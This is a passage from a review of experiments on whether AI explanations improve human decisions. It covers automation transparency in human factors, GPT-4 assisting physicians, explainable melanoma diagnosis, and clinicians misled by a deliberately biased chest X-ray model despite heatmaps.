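Human-factors experiments found larger benefits from explanations than the AI experiments that Haag pooled. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency reduced errors by 0.99 standard deviations. Haag estimated the benefit of adding explanations to advice at 0.09. The benefit in the human-factors experiments was smaller when the automation failed (0.44) than during routine work (1.02), but still several times Haag's estimate.

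Part of the gap probably comes from what the researchers added to the display. In human factors research, transparency can include showing the raw data behind the machine's advice, such as sensor readings or the inputs to a weather forecast. People can learn something new about the situation from raw data, but they rarely do from highlighted words in a review.

New information can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people studied the extra information more closely when the system made no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when a recommendation came with it. They seem to have needed the recommendation to make use of the information.

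Short also lists several experiments in which transparency didn't improve accuracy. In two experiments of her own, people used a forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time to decide whether to close a school because of expected snowfall. Raw data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable. An operator whose system rarely fails may therefore gain the least from seeing its data, and may also be the least prepared when it does fail.

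### Doctors with a chatbot

Clinicians have years of training, and a language model can give them reasons in the form they would expect from a colleague. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 practising doctors to work through five written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus the language model GPT-4. The doctors had to decide how to manage each patient, for example which test or treatment should come next, and their answers were scored using expert guides.

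Doctors with the model scored an average of 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. They scored about the same as the model alone, so the trial found augmentation but no synergy.

The trial shows that a chatbot that can explain itself may improve doctors' decisions, but not that the explanations caused the improvement, because no group received the model's recommendations without its reasoning. Some of the gain might also have come from the extra time, if using the model prompted doctors to think about each case for longer.

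### Dermatologists who felt surer

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested what an explanation adds for clinicians. More than a hundred dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first on their own, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with a diagnosis and an explanation. The AI named the features behind its diagnosis in dermatologists' own terms and marked them on the image.

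| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 66.2% |
| With the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% |
| With diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

The AI's diagnosis improved the dermatologists' accuracy by six points. Adding an explanation improved it by less than one more point, which could easily be due to chance. Yet compared with the diagnosis alone, the explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%.

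The explanations were as close to professional reasoning as designers could reasonably make them, yet they changed the dermatologists' confidence much more than their accuracy. Extra confidence can help a doctor who is right but unsure avoid ordering a needless biopsy. But confidence that rises without accuracy doesn't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to recheck.

Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes. If so, the explanation itself could have contributed even less to accuracy.

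### A biased model and its heatmaps

The harder test is an AI that is wrong in a consistent way. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

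The clinicians worked on two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model on some cases and from a deliberately biased one on others. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points.

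| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians did much worse with the biased model than they had done alone. The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could be useful or zero, but even a 7.2-point recovery would fall well short of making up the loss.

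A clinician could in principle catch a biased model when a heatmap marks a part of the image that has nothing to do with the illness. But the clinician has to decide whether the marked area is in fact irrelevant, the model has picked up something subtle, or the heatmap looks odd only because it is imprecise.

These were written cases, so nobody's health depended on the answers. With a real patient, clinicians might check the AI more carefully, examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but they might also have less time than in the survey. Neither this experiment nor the other two clinical studies can show whether the extra checking or the shorter time would have more influence on a ward.

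### Knowing the work and knowing the machine

Professional training doesn't seem to make ordinary explanations much more useful. Explanations raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about 0.9 points, and that of the hospital clinicians who used the ordinary model by about 1.5. Both gains are close to the one point suggested by Haag's pooled estimate.

Training can help people recognise a bad explanation, as it did for the bird experts in the experiment by Morrison and colleagues.

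Knowing a task well doesn't tell people when a particular machine is likely to fail. The engineering students understood the life-support system well enough to diagnose its faults by hand, and the hospital clinicians were right almost three-quarters of the time unaided. Both groups did worse when a machine misled them than people did without the machine.

Seeing a machine fail may teach people some of what professional training leaves out. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier work with the same simulator in which students who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In their own second experiment, with 88 students, a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice did. Hospitals could have clinicians practise on cases that a model is known to get wrong before they use it with patients.
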